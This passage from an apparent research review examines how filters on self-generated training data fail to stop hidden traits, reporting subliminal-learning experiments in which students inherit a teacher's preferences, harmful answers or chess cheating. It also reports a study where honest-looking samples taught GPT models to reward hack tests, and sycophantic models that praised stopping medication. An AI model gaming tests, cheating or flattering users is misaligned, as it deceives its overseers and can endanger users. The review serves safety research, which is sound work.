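Neither the simple rules nor the model's verdicts did better than keeping a random half of the data. The model's verdicts lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 points compared with that control, which is more than the reported measurement error. The best filter for code was a small classifier trained to distinguish DeepSeek-R1's answers from a weaker model's, and the best for science was a rule that kept the longest answers. Even these filters had no clear advantage over using all the data, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final pipeline. An earlier version of the dataset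 had used answer checks and unit tests.

Filtering the questions was more useful. In mathematics and code, keeping the questions that a model rated as difficult, or that drew long responses from a model, improved results by 4 to 6 points over choosing questions at random. This fits *OpenCodeReasoning*, in which filtering with tests did more harm by removing hard problems than good by removing wrong solutions.

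*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports a similar result for questions about images. Filters for length and difficulty both lowered performance, which the paper attributes to a loss of variety. The final dataset kept all 583,000 examples.

Both studies concern a single round with a strong teacher, so, like *OpenCodeReasoning*, they are weak evidence against filtering self-generated data.

In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem and checked them itself. Training on the first accepted solution to each problem gave better results than training on the larger set of all accepted solutions. One likely reason is that keeping every accepted solution gives easy problems more weight, as it does with a rule-based check.

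### Comparisons over several rounds

Rules and learned scorers should differ most over repeated rounds of training, but experiments with repeated rounds usually vary something other than the choice between them. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It compares training on unchecked mathematics solutions with training on solutions checked for their final answers and for their reasoning.

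Without any check, Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs repeat each other's wording, rose from 0.32 to 0.64. With the reasoning check, it was only 0.35 in the fifth round. The paper's explanation is that an answer check accepts solutions in which two errors cancel, and the model then learns those errors. Early on, when the model produced few correct solutions, the reasoning check could remove too many of them.

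*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) used an exact check throughout and measured the model's performance when the check could choose among its attempts. Over four independent runs, performance improved by an average of 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second on easier problems, and by 5.1 and 2.8 on harder ones. The gains shrank, but the model did not collapse. *Success Can Still Fail* (2026) also selects data by checking whether a task succeeded, in this case file cleanup, but varies the training objective instead of the selector.

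None of these experiments compares a rule-based filter with a learned reward model over repeated rounds of generating, selecting and fine-tuning. There is therefore no direct evidence of how many rounds a reward model's early gains would last, or whether a rule would lose more variety in the meantime.

Such a test would be possible in mathematics and code, where an exact check could measure the quality of both models' output. It would need at least four versions, each keeping the same number of samples per round. One would select samples by a rule, one by a reward model with a fixed pass mark, one by taking the response that the same reward model scores highest, and one at random. According to the selection formula, the reward model's bias would keep growing when it picks the best response but level off with the fixed pass mark. Comparing the two reward-model versions would separate the effect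 of learned scoring from that of ranking.

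## Traits that pass through any filter

A selector evaluates samples one at a time, or at most compares a few responses to the same prompt. This is enough to catch a wrong answer or a rude reply, but not a tendency spread thinly over thousands of samples that are each acceptable on their own.

### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. The experiment works as follows:

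1. Researchers give a model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls.
2. The teacher continues short lists of random numbers.
3. A rule discards every response that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The student, a fresh copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction.

The students mentioned the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favorite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the published paper. Code written by the teacher had the same effect as numbers. When the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers, its students also gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666.

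In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait.

The objection is stronger for ordinary text. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a variant in which the teacher has a favorite country, religion or politician and answers everyday requests. Rules and a judge that knows the preference remove every answer found to show even a subtle sign of it, but students trained on the remaining answers still acquire it. Later investigations found faint traces of the preference in those answers that people and language models could often identify,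 so a better filter might have helped.

### Why filtering leaves the trait in place

The selection formula shows what a filter can't do. Suppose that the same filter, with weight w(x), processes lists from an owl-loving teacher and from a neutral one. Each distribution is multiplied by the same w(x), so w(x) cancels when one is divided by the other. For every list that the filter keeps:

**p_owl,kept(x) / p_neutral,kept(x) = constant · p_owl(x) / p_neutral(x)**

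The constant is the same for all lists. The filter can remove lists, but it doesn't change the relative differences between the two teachers among the lists that remain.

These differences can be tiny in any one list. In an invented example, the neutral teacher writes a certain number once per 1,000 numbers and the owl-loving teacher writes it 1.2 times. About 1.0% of the neutral teacher's ten-number lists contain it, compared with 1.2% of the other's, so finding it in a list is almost no evidence of which teacher wrote the list. In 25,800 lists, however, the number appears about 310 times instead of 258, a gap more than three times normal chance variation. A developer could detect that gap by comparing whole datasets, but only with neutral data to compare against, and the comparison would not show that the gap was related to owls.

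Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much of the signal lies in such frequencies. They replaced every number in the training lists with one drawn at random, matching only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These artificial lists still passed on 40% to 92% of the preference in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. Earlier tests on chat models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The order of the numbers evidently matters too, and how much depends on the model.

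None of this explains why a shift in numbers should affect a model's favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues' explanation relies on the shared base model, and a simplified version goes like this. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that turns the base model into the teacher. On the training prompts, this changes the model's outputs by JΔ, where J records how each output responds to each parameter. One step of training the student to match those outputs moves its parameters by η·JᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is:

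**(η·JᵀJΔ) · Δ = η·|JΔ|² ≥ 0**

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so the student's trait also strengthens or stays the same. A student with a different base model has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only small steps and exact outputs, whereas real students train for many steps on sampled text.

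### Replications and a dispute about method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning was fragile. LoRA is a common method that trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters, and the add-on's size is called its rank. They found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks and absent when they trained the whole model.

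Feng, Springer and colleagues traced the first finding to using one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, students with the lowest ranks acquired the preference most strongly. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully trained student also acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset did not have the same effect as adding new lists. These figures come from the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does. They also suggest that generating more samples, which reduces random error, gives a hidden trait more opportunity to pass to the student.

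Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained with one system prompt often showed the preference only when the same prompt was present. In one case, the student named wolves 50.4% of the time with the matching prompt and 12.9% with an empty one, compared with 8.9% before training. Feng, Springer and colleagues used matching prompts throughout, so their results do not contradict this finding. A developer who tests a model under a different prompt could miss the trait.

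The condition that teacher and student share a base model has also weakened. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models for three animals. Tang and colleagues did find some between models that differed in one or more respects, using many training settings and counting the students whose preference exceeded that of every comparison student:

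| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can transfer between models that don't share a base, but the transfer is usually far weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Differences in base offer little protection with self-generated data, because the generator is the model itself or an earlier version of it, and normally shares its base.

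More complex traits can also pass through filters. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer ordinary requests. They removed requests and answers with words related to counting or spelling, which left 11,000 examples. Training on these raised a student's letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%. In another test, the teacher tried to cheat in every game of chess against a computer program. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%. Those students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the text a filter examines.

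### Traits that come from the selector

A learned scorer can introduce a trait that the generator lacks. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral model wrote five number lists per prompt. A second copy of the model calculated how much more probable each list became when the copy was told that it loved cats, and the list with the largest increase went into the training data. Fine-tuning on these lists raised the preference for cats by 0.9 points over a control. The same method raised the preference for lions by 2.0 points and for pandas by 1.0.

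This selector is artificial because it ranks samples by the bias alone. Using the judge's stated choice between two lists instead gave weaker results, which sometimes went in the wrong direction.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's whole score as the reward in GRPO. The student models wrote numbers or made-up syllables, and the judge's instructions or earlier training gave it a favorite animal. The preference reached the student in 17 of 48 settings, but the effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. Giving both judges' students the same reward removed the effect, and judges from another model family produced no detectable effect.

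A hand-written rule has an advantage over a learned scorer because it has no traits of its own, such as a favorite animal, to pass on. It can still favor some trait by accident, as a rule that selects short answers does. The risk of passing on traits is highest when the scorer is built from the same base model as the generator, which is common.

### Correct answers with unwanted reasoning

Numbers are convenient for experiments, but developers rarely train on them. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) used ordinary programming problems. Each came with several tests, one of them wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating the wrong test as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

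In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected ones without hacks, and checked these with a language model judge and by hand. The hand check removed two or three hacks the judge had missed, leaving 146 samples, all with honest solutions.

Training on these samples with the original instruction still in the prompt made the model hack less often. Removing the instruction first made it hack more often on new problems of the same type than it did before training.

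The researchers attribute the tendency to the reasoning in the samples. The model mentioned the tests in half of the samples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one sample, a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model considered writing a special case to satisfy that test, then wrote the correct program. The answer was honest, but training on it also reinforced the habit of looking for ways around the tests, now without any instruction to do so.

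Subliminal learning may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same samples, and each hacked more if the instruction had been removed than if it had been kept. Compared with before training, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. Training thus seems to move a model towards the tendency in the samples, which can raise or lower its hacking rate.

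The researchers did not run a test without the reasoning, which would have shown whether the final programs carry any of the effect. They confirmed the result only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they don't believe it explains why leading models hack today.

The same mechanism can be useful, because a filter that checks only the outcome keeps good reasoning as well as bad. Kutasov and colleagues made use of this when they removed extra ethical instructions before training.

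### Passing on a trait and strengthening it

Experiments by Roe and colleagues are the best evidence that traits surviving a filter usually don't grow with every round. The traits the researchers planted rarely grew without a selector.

The researchers also repeated fine-tuning runs that had amplified a trait, changing only the random choices. When they reused the same first model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again, and 36 of those involved hopelessness. When they also retrained the first model, only one of 170 repeats did. This second result makes amplification look more fragile than it is, because the retrained first model often failed to acquire the trait, so there was nothing to amplify.

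Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew, but the loss was not always visible. Some sycophantic models stayed fluent while praising plans to stop taking medication.

With preference training, by contrast, mystical language grew strongly, contempt for humanity moderately and harmful advice only slightly when each round continued from the latest model and favored that model's responses over the original model's. Continuing from the latest model does not by itself explain this growth, because document training that also continued from the latest model, but without a preference, produced none.

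A simple model shows how these results fit together. Let s be the strength of a trait above the original model's level, a the share of it that the next model inherits, and b the push that selection or preference adds in each round:

**s_new = a · s_old + b**

With a starting strength of 10 and invented values for a and b, the trait develops as follows:

| Inheritance and push | Start | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
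|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inheritance, no push (a = 1, b = 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Partial inheritance, no push (a = 0.8, b = 0) | 10 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Full inheritance with a push (a = 1, b = 4) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| Partial inheritance with a push (a = 0.8, b = 4) | 10 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.9 |

Subliminal learning and the perfect-labels study show that *a* can stay above zero after filtering. The students in *Beyond Owls* remained below their teachers, which suggests that *a* is usually below 1, so a trait fades when it is copied without selection. Repeated preference supplies *b*. Restarting from the original model mostly prevented growth in the preference experiments. It probably lowers *a*, so that a trait levels off instead of growing without limit. In the earlier example of two writing styles, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.2, with strength measured as the logarithm of the ratio between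 the styles. *b* can also be positive for a trait that nobody selects for directly, if that trait tends to accompany quality.

By the same reasoning, a scorer that detects an unwanted trait only slightly better than chance could still reduce it over many rounds, because b would be negative. A filter that can't detect the trait at all leaves b at zero.

Repeating training with the same biased judge does not always increase the judge's effect. Magistrali and colleagues ran a second round with the same judge and compared models trained to follow its choices with models trained to do the opposite. With fine-tuning, the gap between the two groups in preference for lions grew from 2.26 to 3.72 points, and the gaps for cats and pandas grew too. With DPO, all three gaps shrank.

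Most of this evidence comes from small models. Tang and colleagues mainly used models with 160 million parameters, and Kim and Choi used models with 1 to 1.7 billion. Roe and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion, but with small datasets and only 12 questions per trait. Researchers also planted nearly all of these traits deliberately, through instructions or extra training, and chose traits that are easy to recognize. A trait that arises by accident in ordinary training may be weaker or more deeply rooted, and developers would have to know it was there before they could test for it.
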